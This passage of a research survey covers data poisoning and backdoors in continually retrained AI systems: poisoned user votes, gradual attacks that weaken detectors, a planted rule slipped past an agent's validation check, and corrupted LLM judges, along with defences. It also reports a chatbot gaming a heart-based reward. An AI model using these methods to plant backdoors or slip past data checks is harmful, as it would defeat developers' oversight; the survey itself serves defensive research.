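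As in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. When 10,000 ordinary ratings diluted the false financial news to about 1 in 100, the model still chose the false option 73% of the time. The researchers suggest that because the ordinary ratings concern other subjects, they do little to cancel the attacker's votes.

The attack was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers. Even with 2,000 poisoned ratings in a set of 5,000, it went back to its original answers about the animal and the financial news. With 5,000 in a set of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was an exception. With just 200 poisoned ratings, the model wrote the planted security flaw in 60% of its solutions, perhaps because it could already produce the insecure pattern and training only had to make it more likely to do so.

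The attack's success also depended on the training method. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), the rates were about 11% in multiple choice and 5% in free answers. This is a much smaller effect than the main result, though the paper calls the two comparable.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap between preferring an answer and writing it. The researchers poisoned 10% of the pairs in DPO training to make models speak negatively about AI. The models learned to rate the poisoned answers as more likely than the clean ones, but this carried over only partly to what they wrote. Sanderson and colleagues got a much stronger backdoor from DPO with far less poison, so DPO doesn't reliably protect against poisoning. Their backdoor may have been stronger because they trained the whole model, while the BenchDoor experiment trained a small set of added weights.

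Hillel and colleagues simulated the votes and trained each model once. Their experiments show that votes can plant a behaviour, but they did not test whether the behaviour would grow if users rated the new model and the developer trained on those ratings too.

### What limits the attack in practice

Malicious users have much less influence when they have fewer options to choose from. In the two-output example, users choose from a very large number of outputs, so malicious users can usually find the planted one. If users see only two at a time, an output with a 1% share appears in about 2% of choices, so malicious users rarely get a chance to pick it. With indifferent honest users, its share then rises only from 1% to 1.02% in the first round and takes about 240 rounds to reach half. With an honest weight of 0.5, it dies out. But a chatbot user who can prompt the model into giving the planted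 answer doesn't have to wait for it to appear.

Developers may also train a reward model on users' votes, then use it to train the chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Meta researchers trained one to predict whether a user would give an answer a heart. They gave its score a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, whose reward models learned from expert annotators. The heavier weight produced 28% more heart reactions in a live test.

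A false claim that earned hearts would therefore still have to do well on the other two scores. The heart model also seems to have learned mostly about tone, which might make it less likely to pass on one specific false fact. But it had weaknesses. The chatbot learned to earn hearts by ending its messages with affectionate goodbyes, and the researchers deliberately left adversarial examples in the heart model's training data, relying on the safety score to offset them.

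A later Meta project relied even less on users' votes. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model for chatting with fictional characters, eight of which Meta released publicly. The main reward came from trained annotators, because the signals from users were noisy even after heavy filtering. Meta used predictions of whether users would give a thumbs up or continue the conversation only to help select examples for fine-tuning.

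Meta also removed near-duplicate prompts and capped each character at 3% of the conversations. Both rules would probably hamper an attacker who casts hundreds of votes on similar prompts, though neither specifically targets poisoning.

However, reward models can fail over repeated rounds if the developer retrains them on the chatbot's own outputs. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that the chatbot can learn to exploit errors in the reward model, and that feedback on the resulting outputs then reinforces those errors. The same process might strengthen an attacker's planted behaviour if that behaviour happened to exploit such an error, though the paper doesn't test this.

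Pooling votes from many users, the most obvious protection, works only where many users vote on the same kind of output. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) showed that choosing who judges which answer can change what a model learns from a small panel, even when everybody votes honestly. Three people judged each chatbot answer, and the researchers used past votes to assign the judges. In one test, this raised the share of new answers that the trained model flagged as unsafe from 16% to 72%, although each person judged as many answers as before. In another test, the share rose only from 0% to 5%. On a public platform, users largely choose what to rate, so attackers can concentrate on subjects where few others vote.

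Rare subjects may get very few honest votes. In Han and colleagues' data, only about 0.1% of messages received a heart. At that rate, a subject that comes up in 10,000 messages per round gets about ten honest hearts. An attacker who adds 200 fake hearts casts about 95% of the votes on that subject, even if the platform has millions of honest voters.

For that subject, φ in Wei and Zhang's rule is then 0.95 instead of 0.02. If honest users still give the planted output half the weight of the ordinary one, its share rises from 1% to 32% in one round and to 92% in the next. For a backdoor with a secret trigger, φ could be 1 because the attacker may be the only voter.

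## Can a poisoned model weaken the checks on its next training data?

Many developers screen new data before training on it. If the current model does the screening, poison that gets through once can make it easier for more to get through next time.

Suppose a detector in a water plant raises an alarm when a tank's level is more than 5 cm from its recent average, currently 50 cm. The operator regularly retrains the detector on the readings that raised no alarm. An attacker wants it to accept a reading of 60 cm, but the highest it accepts now is 55. Enough readings of 55 raise the average to 51, and after retraining the detector accepts 56. If the attacker keeps feeding it the highest reading it accepts, it eventually accepts 60.

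Screening the retraining data slows the attacker down. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) points out that when retraining uses only data that raised no alarms, the attacker has to make changes gradually, and the poisoned data must itself escape detection.

### Boiling the frog

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) named this kind of attack "boiling frog", after the folk tale about a frog in slowly heating water. They studied a detector for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns that explain most of the normal variation in a network's traffic, and it raised an alarm when too much of the traffic didn't fit those patterns.

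Before launching the flood, the attacker adds junk traffic, called chaff, along the same route. The extra variation pulls the detector's patterns towards that route, so the flood looks more ordinary.

The simulated operator retrained the detector from scratch every week on the previous week's traffic, leaving out anything the detector had flagged. The attacker added more chaff each week, raising average traffic on the affected links by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of attacks. After three weeks of poisoning, it missed 50% at the 5% growth rate and more than 70% at the 15% rate.

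An attacker who wanted to reach 50% in a single week had to raise traffic by about 18%. The researchers conclude that the gradual attack needs far less chaff. But three weeks of 5% growth compound to nearly 16%, so the gradual attack's main advantage may be that no single week shows a large jump.

The 15% schedule gives the clearest sign that the detector weakened. The detector rejected a fairly large share of the chaff at first but only about 5% after a month, even though the attacker was adding much more by then. On the three slower schedules, it rejected only about 5% from the start, so it had little room to weaken.

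Each week's detector learned only from the previous week's traffic, so old poison could affect later detectors only through what the filter let in. If the attacker stopped, a week of clean traffic should largely restore the detector, so the poison accumulates rather than compounds.

The gradual attacks also ran on simulated traffic. The researchers had six months of real data, but it changed so much that the detector often performed badly from one week to the next even without an attacker.

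The loop can also work against the attacker. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) describes the same attacks on a sturdier detector, which replaced averages with medians and similar measures that extreme values barely affect. When chaff grew by 2% a week, this detector missed fewer than 20% of attacks after ten weeks, while the original missed more than 50%. On the two fastest schedules, the sturdier detector's miss rate peaked after a few weeks and then fell because it rejected more and more of the growing chaff.

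### How far can the attacker move the boundary?

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, answered this question for a very simple detector. It stores the average of n training points and accepts a new point if it lies within a distance r of that average. The attacker's best strategy is to place each poisoned point at distance r from the average, in the direction of the point they eventually want the detector to accept.

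Let D be the distance the average has moved, measured in multiples of r, and let i be the number of poisoned points. Suppose first that the attacker supplies all the new data. If the detector averages over everything it has ever seen, each poisoned point moves the average less than the one before, because there are more points to outweigh. Adding up the steps gives:

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n), so the attacker needs i ≥ n(e^D − 1)

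If the detector instead keeps a window of fixed size n, each new point replaces old data and every step has the same length, 1/n:

D = i/n, so the attacker needs i = nD

With 1,000 points at the start, the attacker needs roughly this many poisoned points:

| Distance to move, in multiples of r | All data kept | Window of 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |
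| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 |

Forgetting old data therefore helps the attacker a great deal when the attack lies far from the boundary, because honest data never builds up enough to outweigh the poison. But when Kloft and Laskov measured 20 real types of attack on a web server, all of them lay within about 0.18r of the boundary, where keeping all the data hardly helps the defender.

Keeping everything also means that the detector can't adjust when normal behaviour changes, and that the poison stays in the average forever, whereas a window eventually drops it. The protection comes from averaging, so it may not carry over to language models. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, adding clean text did little to weaken a backdoor.

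### When the attacker supplies only part of the data

Now suppose that a fraction ν of the new points come from the attacker and the rest are honest. With a fixed window, Kloft and Laskov show that the expected shift follows a rule that can be written as:

D(i+1) = (1 − 1/n + ν/n) × D(i) + ν/n

Here i counts all new points. The formula has the same form as the one for a backdoor's strength at the start of the report. Retention is 1 − 1/n, because each new point replaces 1/n of the window, and the fresh dose is ν/n. The ν/n inside the bracket is the feedback gain, which arises because the boundary has moved, so the attacker can place the next point further out.

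The expression in brackets stays below 1 as long as some of the data is honest, so the weakened check doesn't make the shift compound. Instead, the shift rises toward a limit of ν/(1 − ν). If the attacker leaves, ν becomes zero and the shift fades.

The next table shows how much the weakened check adds. In the middle column, the original detector keeps deciding which data to accept, so the attacker can't take advantage of the moving boundary. (These figures follow from the same model but aren't in the paper.)

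| Attacker's share of new data | Ceiling with the original check | Ceiling with the updated check |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05r | 0.053r |
| 15% | 0.15r | 0.18r |
| 50% | 0.5r | 1r |
| 95% | 0.95r | 19r |

The weakened check makes almost no difference for an attacker who supplies a small share of the data, but it matters greatly for one who supplies most of it. An attacker is unlikely to supply most of the data across a whole platform, but could cast 95% of the votes on a rare subject, as the previous section showed. A check that is applied to each subject separately might then change a great deal.

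In the tests on real web requests, an attacker had to supply about 5% to 15% of the traffic, depending on the type of attack. The theory predicted this minimum fairly accurately. For one attack it predicted 15.2%, and the poisoning failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

However, the ceiling assumes that the detector keeps accepting all honest data. Once the detector has moved far enough, it starts to reject some, which raises the attacker's share of the remaining data and could speed up the shift. If an attacker supplies 5% of the traffic and the detector rejects 90% of the honest traffic, the attacker's share of the training data rises to about 34%.

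Kloft and Laskov therefore suggest tracking the false-alarm rate. If it exceeds a limit, the operator stops updating and goes back to a safe version. With an attacker share of 5% and a false-alarm limit of 0.5%, the ceiling is about 0.058r, slightly above the 0.053r in the table.

Results for neural-network detectors in industrial plants are mixed. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) found them fairly resistant to gradual poisoning when the operator blended new data with some of the old. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) reports successful attacks on similar detectors.

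### An agent that rewrites its own instructions

Instead of screening the data, a developer can test the updated system on a validation set and keep the update only if the score improves. *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (Koh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when an attacker poisons that test.

The attack targeted SkillOpt, a system that improves an AI agent by editing a text file of instructions, called a Skill, without changing the model's weights. In each step, the agent attempts some training tasks, and the system compares its answers with reference answers. A second copy of the model, the Analyst, studies the failures and proposes edits. SkillOpt adopts the edited Skill only if it scores higher on the validation set than the best version so far.

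The attacker could contribute questions and reference answers but couldn't change the model or the Skill. In the poisoned examples, the question contained a trigger and the reference answer was a fixed phrase. An agent that answered the question correctly therefore appeared to have failed, and the Analyst looked for a rule to explain the failure.

In one experiment, the researchers poisoned 10 of 100 training questions and varied how many of the 100 validation questions were poisoned. When none were, the Analyst repeatedly proposed the attacker's rule, but SkillOpt never selected a version containing it. When 5, 10 or 20 were poisoned, SkillOpt adopted the rule and kept it to the end. Each result comes from a single run, so the experiment shows that poisoned validation questions can lead SkillOpt to adopt an attacker's rule, but not how often this happens.

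In the 10% run, SkillOpt probably replaced the previous best Skill with one that was slightly worse at the real task. The new Skill scored 77, against 70 for the previous one. It got all 10 poisoned questions right and 67 of the 90 clean ones. If the previous Skill got none of the poisoned questions right, as seems likely, it answered 70 clean ones correctly.

The same arithmetic would later help the rule persist. A Skill without it would lose the points for all ten poisoned questions, so it would need more than ten extra correct answers on clean questions to score higher. This differs from the loop in the water-tank example because adopting the rule doesn't weaken the validation set.

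### Why a clean validation set isn't enough

A clean validation set doesn't reliably block the attack either. Koh and colleagues' main experiment used 400 training questions, 30% of them poisoned, and a completely clean validation set. SkillOpt adopted the rule in all three runs. Each final Skill produced the attacker's phrase on all 200 triggered test questions and on none of the 200 clean ones.

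The rule passed the test because SkillOpt accepts or rejects a whole bundle of edits at once. In a follow-up test, a neutral version of the rule left the average validation score unchanged at 17%. A useful edit raised the score to 37.3%, and both together scored 37.8%. The planted rule therefore passed because it was bundled with the useful edit. Even alone, the rule passed in 3 of 10 attempts, because the agent's answers varied from one attempt to the next.

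In two of the three main runs, SkillOpt also wrote the rule into a section that the Analyst wasn't allowed to edit in its ordinary steps. That section is meant to preserve lessons from previous rounds, so it resembles the methods for reducing forgetting discussed earlier.

The attack didn't persist when the agent had to use tools to edit spreadsheets. The attacker wanted the agent to finish the task and also write a phrase into a particular cell. None of the three runs with poisoned training tasks kept the exact rule, and the agent never produced the phrase on 120 triggered tasks when using the final Skills. Even when the attacker also poisoned a quarter of the validation tasks, no final Skill contained the exact rule.

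This seems to have been luck rather than a defence. The Analyst had instructions to write general advice and leave out specific values, so it dropped the attacker's phrase. When the researchers relaxed that instruction, the Analyst proposed the exact rule in all three runs. In two of them, a limit on edits per step then removed the rule. In the third, it survived and worked on 32 of 40 triggered tasks.

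A planted rule in a text file is also much easier to remove than a backdoor in a model's weights. When the researchers deleted the rule from one Skill, the attack success rate fell from 100% to zero, and the agent answered just as many clean questions correctly. The study therefore shows how poison passes a validation test but gives little evidence of how long it would last in a retrained model.

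### Language models that filter and grade

AI developers use models to choose training text, remove bad examples (as with Grok 4.6) and score answers. If one of these models has a backdoor, or learned from the same poisoned data as the model being trained, it might approve examples that a clean model would reject.

Some existing filters already let through so much poison that a poisoned model could do little to weaken them further. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested a widely used quality filter on text from Poison Fountain, a project that feeds corrupted text to AI companies' web crawlers. The filter rated 42.6% of this text good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English web pages. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and an LLM judge on 100 poisoned examples hidden among 5,040 harmless ones. Most configurations found none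 of the poison.

A perplexity filter, which removes text that a language model predicts poorly, could plausibly weaken in the same way as the water-tank detector. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, only this filter reacted to a backdoor with a rare-word trigger, and it removed just 3.4 percentage points more of the poisoned reviews than of the clean ones. If a developer used the latest model as the filter, and that model had already learned the poison, it would predict similar text more easily, so the next poisoned batch would be more likely to pass. This is conjecture, and the published data pipelines in the study don't include a perplexity filter.

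There is good evidence that an attacker can corrupt an LLM judge, a model that grades text. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) tripled the score a judge gave to the attacker's model by poisoning 1% of the judge's training data. When 10% of the data was poisoned, judges that screened prompts for toxic content passed 89% of the toxic ones. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes an attack that changes only the judge's written scoring instructions. The resulting bias can carry over into models trained on the judge's preferences.

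*Alignment Tampering* (2026) comes closest to the full loop, because the model's own outputs corrupt the reward model that grades them. In one test, the model's better answers also tended to contain the word "AI". Reward models trained on preferences between its answers learned to favour the word, scoring the answer with "AI" higher in 63–97% of pairs. These included three reward models designed to be robust. Four reward models not trained on those preferences did so in only 13–30% of pairs. A reward model trained on a biased model's output can therefore reward the bias, and the next model may show more of it.

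Using the same tool for two checks can also hide errors when there is no attacker. Researchers have used Perspective API, which scores how toxic a text is, both to filter training data and to grade the resulting models. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) explains that if the tool wrongly flags the language of some communities, the filter removes that language from the training data. The same tool then gives a good score to the model that never learned it. A backdoored filter could hide its own mistakes in the same way if it also served as the final test, so it matters whether the two checks are independent, as a later section discusses.

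No published experiment appears to have run the whole loop on a language model for several rounds, with each poisoned model or grader choosing the training data for the next. Roe and colleagues ran many cycles of preference training, but they fixed the labelling rule in advance, so the labelling could not drift from one cycle to the next. The evidence that checks weaken over several rounds still comes from much simpler detectors, and the attacker had to keep adding poisoned data to weaken them.

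## Are there attacks that no continual learner can withstand?

In theory, such attacks exist. If an attacker can push the data in the same direction in every round, a learner that sees only that data can't distinguish the attack from a real change in the world. Hu and Duan proved a version of this for the general update rule described earlier, and identified other attacks that a developer can provably withstand.

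### What the theory measures

Hu and Duan judge a model by its excess risk, which is its expected error on the data from all rounds minus the error of the best possible single model:

excess risk of w = Σ E_t[error of w] − min_v Σ E_t[error of v]

Here E_t is the average over clean data of the kind that arrives in round t, and v ranges over all possible models. If the best possible classifier would get 4% of inputs wrong on average and the deployed one gets 7% wrong, the excess is three percentage points per round. In this theory, a learner withstands an attack if its error approaches the best possible as the rounds continue.

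The update rule penalises any move away from the old weights, w(t−1). Hu and Duan write the penalty for new weights w as:

½‖w − w(t−1)‖²_H

The matrix H sets how heavily the rule penalises each direction of change, and the developer can choose a new H every round. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is one way to choose H. Another is to make H infinitely large, which amounts to rejecting the round's data.

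The attacker knows the current model and the data. Hu and Duan call an attack frequent if the number of poisoned rounds grows in proportion to the total, such as one round in ten, and infrequent if that number stays fixed however long training continues. The attacker also has a budget that limits the average squared size of the changes in each poisoned round. The budget counts as bounded if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. An attack is shifted if its changes push the data in a consistent direction. The changes in an unshifted attack average out to zero, like noise, but the attacker can still aim them where they do the most damage.

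| Poisoned rounds | Size of each change | Consistent direction? | Does the error provably approach the best possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Yes | No guarantee |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | No guarantee |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | Yes, with a check on each update |
| Frequent | Bounded | No | Yes |

### Why a steady shift wins

The proof uses a model with a single parameter. Imagine a system that estimates a quantity whose true value is 10. It starts from a guess of 0 and updates as follows:

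new estimate = 0.8 × old estimate + 0.2 × new reading

The attacker adds 2 to every reading. Leaving out random noise, the estimates are:

| Round | Clean readings of 10 | Poisoned readings of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 8.9 | 10.7 |
| 20 | 9.9 | 11.9 |
| 50 | 10.0 | 12.0 |

The developer could try to protect the system by giving new readings less weight. If c(t) is the weight on the old estimate in round t, the poisoned estimate after T rounds is:

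12 − 12 × c(1) × c(2) × … × c(T)

If the product shrinks to zero, the estimate ends at 12. If it doesn't, the initial guess of 0 permanently affects the estimate, which wouldn't reach 10 even with clean data. No schedule of weights guarantees the right answer whether the data is clean or poisoned.

This attack accumulates but doesn't compound. In the formula at the start of the report, retention is 0.8 and the fresh dose is 0.4, so the error climbs to a ceiling of 2. A learner can therefore fail permanently without any feedback, as long as the attacker keeps access.

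The example also supports the broader conclusion that even a cleverer learner than those the theorem covers can't distinguish this attack from a real change without some other source of information. If the true value had risen to 12 with no attacker, the readings would be exactly the same, so any method that correctly answered 12 then would be wrong in the poisoned case.

The second indefensible case differs because the attacker's noise has no consistent direction and so tends to cancel out. Averaging 100 equally noisy readings divides the standard deviation of the error by 10, so noise with a standard deviation of 10 still leaves the average off by about 1. Over 10,000 rounds, the attacker would need a standard deviation of 100 to do the same damage. This case is less worrying in practice, because the changes have to keep getting larger and a simple limit on extreme values might stop them.

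### Comparing two updates

A developer might look for infrequent attacks by watching for unusually large updates, but a clean round can also cause a large update if it corrects damage from an earlier attack.

Suppose earlier poison has pushed the estimate in the example up to 30. Two clean readings of 10 bring it down to 26 and then 22.8, so both updates are large but harmless. If the second reading is instead a malicious 26, the estimate stays at 26, and a developer who watches only the size of updates sees nothing wrong.

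Hu and Duan's task-to-task check compares two consecutive updates in a way that cancels the influence of the older model. With one parameter and a constant weight c on the old estimate, the score works out as:

|latest update − c × previous update| / (1 − c)

For the two clean readings, the updates are −4 and −3.2, and the score is |−3.2 + 3.2|/0.2 = 0. With the malicious reading, the updates are −4 and 0, and the score is 3.2/0.2 = 16. This score equals the gap between the two readings, 26 and 10, and does not depend on the corrupted starting point of 30.

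With one parameter, the developer could compare the readings directly. The check is more useful when the model has many weights and the developer no longer has the previous round's data. Two rounds of data for such a model may contain information about different features, so the check compares the updates only along directions that both datasets cover. If the score is unusually high, the developer discards both rounds because they can't tell which one was poisoned.

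The full calculation requires storing about 3p² numbers for a model with p weights. For a billion weights, that is three quintillion numbers, which is too many to store, but an approximation reduces the storage to a small multiple of p.

### What the guarantee requires

Hu and Duan prove that with this check, the final error shrinks roughly in proportion to:

K²/(εT)

K is the number of poisoned rounds, T is the total number of rounds, and ε is the accepted probability of a false alarm at some point in the series. To avoid false alarms over a long series, the threshold has to rise with √(T/ε), so a poisoned round can shift the data by about that much without detection. Each round contributes about 1/T of the final model, so K undetected rounds can move it by about K/√(εT). Squaring this gives the expression above.

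With ten poisoned rounds and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the expression is 20 after 100 rounds and 0.2 after 10,000. These figures leave out constants that depend on the data, but they suggest the guarantee may offer little assurance over a short series of rounds. A developer who retrained every three months would need 25 years to complete 100 rounds.

The proof also assumes a linear model, clean data of the same kind in every round, and an attacker who changes only the labels. The guarantee doesn't extend to a commercial language model, even though Hu and Duan argue that large neural networks sometimes behave approximately like linear models.

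The check is weak against an attack that starts and then continues. This is the frequent, shifted case, for which the theorem rules out a guarantee. If the readings go from 10 to 12 and stay there, the score is 2 in the first poisoned round and may raise an alarm. If it does, the developer discards two rounds and carries on. The next two readings are both 12, so the score is 0 and the system accepts them. A gradual shift, like the "boiling frog" attacks in the previous section, might never raise an alarm.

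When noise is frequent but bounded, rejecting suspicious rounds would mean rejecting nearly all of them. Hu and Duan instead choose H to make the model less sensitive to the attack. An attacker with a fixed budget does the most damage by concentrating it on the direction in which noise moves the model most. The defence reduces the largest sensitivities until several directions are equally sensitive, so the attacker no longer has a single best direction to target.

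### The experiments

Hu and Duan split each of two standard image collections, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, into 100 rounds of 500 training images and poisoned ten rounds. For CIFAR-100, they trained only the last layer of a classifier on top of a frozen pretrained model, and the attacker added 10 to every input feature. For CIFAR-10, they trained a small network from scratch.

The check found all the poisoned rounds in both experiments. On CIFAR-100, the model with the check stayed nearly as accurate as one that was never attacked, while ordinary EWC learned more slowly. The attacked models' accuracy looked stable, so a developer watching only accuracy could easily have missed the attack.

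A replay method called iCaRL did better than EWC against the ten poisoned rounds because it mixed stored clean images into each update. But iCaRL did much worse than EWC when the attacker could poison every round with bounded noise. Replay therefore helps when the stored examples are mostly clean, but it isn't a general defence.

These results support the theory, but the attack on the ten rounds was crude. It added the same large number to every feature, which should produce a conspicuous score. The experiments didn't include an attacker who knew about the check and kept each change just below the threshold.

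### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem proves that bad cases exist, but not that every learner fails whenever poisoning is frequent. The attacker in the proof poisons every round, whereas the definition of "frequent" also covers poisoning one round in ten. In the one-parameter example, a developer could probably recognise ten odd readings among a hundred, so the proof shouldn't be taken to mean that every fixed share of poisoned rounds makes the learner fail.

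It also treats any lasting error as a failure, however small. An attacker who permanently shifts the estimate from 10 to 10.01 has prevented convergence, though the difference may not matter.

The theory leaves out replay, but other experiments suggest that replay methods have similar problems. In *PACOL*, Liu and Ditzler (2023) attacked learners that use deep generative replay. The simplest attack added mislabelled examples of an old task to a later task's training data. A stealthier version slightly altered the later task's own examples so that training on them would change the weights in nearly the same way as training on the mislabelled ones. Both attacks could make the learner forget the old task.

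Excess risk can also hide damage concentrated in one task. In an experiment in *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a network learned five versions of a digit-recognition task with EWC. Poison in the fifth task cut accuracy on the first from 90% to 60%, but average accuracy across all five fell only from 95% to 88%. Accuracy on the fifth task, the only one that a developer who had kept no old data could have checked, was 96% instead of 97%.

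Backdoors are the biggest omission from Hu and Duan's guarantees. A backdoor barely affects excess risk if its trigger almost never appears in ordinary inputs, so a model could converge perfectly by their standard and still contain one. The guarantees don't rule out most of the attacks in earlier sections.

Triggers, however, do raise a similar problem of telling an attack from the real world. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions about the data, a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature. They pasted hats onto some of the cat photos in a large image collection without changing any labels. The trained classifier then tended to label other images "cat" when the researchers added a hat. They also found that adding a tennis ball to an image could make a classifier label it "tennis ball", although nobody had poisoned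 that classifier's data.

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, meaning that adding one more training example with that feature changes the model's output most. A detector based on this assumption worked against a range of standard attacks. It might work less well if an attacker adds a few poisoned examples in each round of retraining, because the trigger may not be the strongest feature in any single round's data. This is conjecture, because they studied datasets that a developer uses once.

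### Does retraining from scratch escape the problem?

Retraining from scratch doesn't help if every reading in the archive is 2 too high. The average of those readings is still 12.

If some rounds are clean, the answer depends on whether the developer keeps the rounds separate. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, studied learning from several data sources when an attacker controls some of them. They proved that merging all the data first can always fail, even if the developer then uses a robust training method. They also cite a 1993 result for a single dataset. If an attacker corrupts each example with probability α, no method can guarantee an error below α/(1 − α), however much data it has. For α = 5%, that is about 5.3%. (The ceiling for the simple anomaly detector in the previous section has the same form.)

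If the developer keeps data from different sources separate and the attacker controls fewer than half of the sources, one method can bring the error close to the lowest possible as each source supplies more data. Adding more sources of the same size may not reduce the error.

Treating each retraining round as a source might therefore help a developer, provided that most rounds are entirely clean. An attacker can break this condition by putting a little poison into every round. The result also assumes that all the clean sources contain the same kind of data, but developers often retrain because the data has changed.

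### Does trusted data escape it?

A learner can use trusted data to tell an attack from a real change when the other data fits both equally well. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) gives the example of a dataset in which half the points are real and half are fake copies shifted by a large amount. Nobody can tell from the data alone which half is real. But a learner can produce a short list of answers, at least one of them close to the truth, and then use a few verified points to identify the right one.

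In the running example, the list would contain 10 and 12. If individual readings vary with a standard deviation of 1, the average of nine verified readings is accurate to about 0.33, which is enough to choose between the two.

The same approach can work when most of the data is fake. If a fraction α is real, the list needs roughly 1/α answers, and the number of verified points needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. But when Charikar and colleagues' method estimates an average, its error grows roughly as 1/√α, so when only a tenth of the data is real, the error is about three times the real data's spread. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms produced only such rough lists. A developer could therefore use the verified points to pick the best answer on the list and still be far from the true average.

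For a model that keeps learning, the trusted data also has to be recent. A verified reading of 10 from last year can't show whether a current reading of 12 comes from an attack or a real change. The developer needs new verified data whenever the true value might have changed.

Even recent trusted data can't distinguish a clean model from a backdoored one if none of the verified examples contains the trigger.

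### Guarantees that depend on time

Most provable defences assume a limit on how many examples the attacker can poison. This assumption poorly suits data from web pages or user accounts, where one person can easily add thousands of examples. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) instead assumes a limit on when the attacker was active and allows any number of poisoned examples in that period.

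They measure earliness, which is how long before the end of data collection the poisoning began, and duration, which is the time between the first and last poisoned examples. The attacker may choose when to add an example but can't give it a false date. Developers can enforce this for web data by recording when they first collected each page.

Their defence, temporal aggregation, trains a separate model on each month's data and takes a vote among the most recent models. Suppose 24 monthly models classify a headline, and the attacker started poisoning the data six months ago, so the 18 older models are clean. If 13 of those label the headline "politics" and five label it "world news", the attacker can at most turn all six newer votes into "world news". "Politics" still wins by 13 to 11, however much poison those six months contained.

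The guarantee applies to each input separately, including one with a trigger. If the margin is large enough, poison from the last six months can't have changed the answer to that input. The guarantee is therefore more useful against backdoors than one about average accuracy.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on nearly 192,000 news headlines from 71 months, sorted into 41 categories. Each month's classifier was a small layer on top of a frozen pretrained language model. With 24 models voting, a sizeable share of the predictions were provably safe from attacks that began up to 8–11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6–9 months. The 8–11 month figure is close to the best possible, because even a unanimous vote of 24 models can be overturned if more than half of them are poisoned.

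Even without an attack, the best single classifier, trained on the latest month, got only 54% of headlines right. Whether adding older data helped depended on the subject. Training on 12 months instead of one raised accuracy on college news from 42% to 57% but cut it on world news from 59% to 26%.

Temporal aggregation gives up the efficiency of starting each monthly model from the previous one's weights. Old poison therefore can't build up in the weights, and its effect disappears once the affected models leave the vote. However, all the classifiers share a frozen language model. A backdoor there could influence every vote, and the guarantee assumes that the language model is clean.

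Feedback could also break the guarantee. If a poisoned model writes or labels next month's data, the poisoning continues after the attacker stops. The developer would have to count that month as poisoned too, and the true duration of the poisoning might be much longer than the time the attacker was active.

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, developed certificates against an attacker who watches every update and chooses the next poisoned example based on what they see. They point out that Wang and Feizi's attacker poisons the whole dataset at once. The voting argument should still hold against an adaptive attacker, though, because it is based on the number of models the attacker could reach and makes no assumptions about the poison in them.

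Unlike Hu and Duan, Bose and colleagues don't ask whether the error disappears. They calculate an upper limit on the average damage over an endless series of updates. In the one-parameter example, suppose that 5% of readings come from the attacker and that the system rejects any reading more than 2 away from the true value. The attacker can then shift the estimate by at most 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 on average, however long the attack lasts. (A real system doesn't know the true value, so it would have to set the limit in some other way.)

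They computed such limits for running averages and for linear classifiers, with 1–5% of the data poisoned. In their image tests, three kinds of attack all did less damage than the certified limit. They also applied the method to a reward model trained on ratings of chatbot answers, but this was a simple linear model on top of fixed features. The certificates do not yet cover deep networks that learn from human feedback.

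## What can a developer do between rounds?

A developer can reduce each term in the formula for a backdoor's strength. Screening new data lowers the fresh dose, removing or overwriting what the model has already learned lowers retention, and keeping the model from influencing its own training data lowers the feedback gain. Developers usually need more than one of these measures, because a data filter can't remove a backdoor already in the weights, and a repaired model can pick up a new one from the next batch of data.

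### Keeping poison out of new data

**Provenance records.** Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers record the address and collection date of every web page they train on, and log every change they make to the data. Once somebody finds a poisoned page, the developer can use these records to look up everything else from the same source and every round that used it. The records don't show whether a page is poisoned in the first place. Banerjee and Aarne don't measure how much this helps, and they warn that the extra work discourages companies.

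A developer can filter out examples that look poisoned. Banerjee and Aarne consider a filter that catches 99.9% of poison, used by a developer who trains on 100 trillion tokens. They calculate that an attacker would have to publish about 250,000 poisoned documents to get 250 through, the number that worked in experiments by Souly and colleagues. Those 250,000 documents would make up only 0.00029% of the training text.

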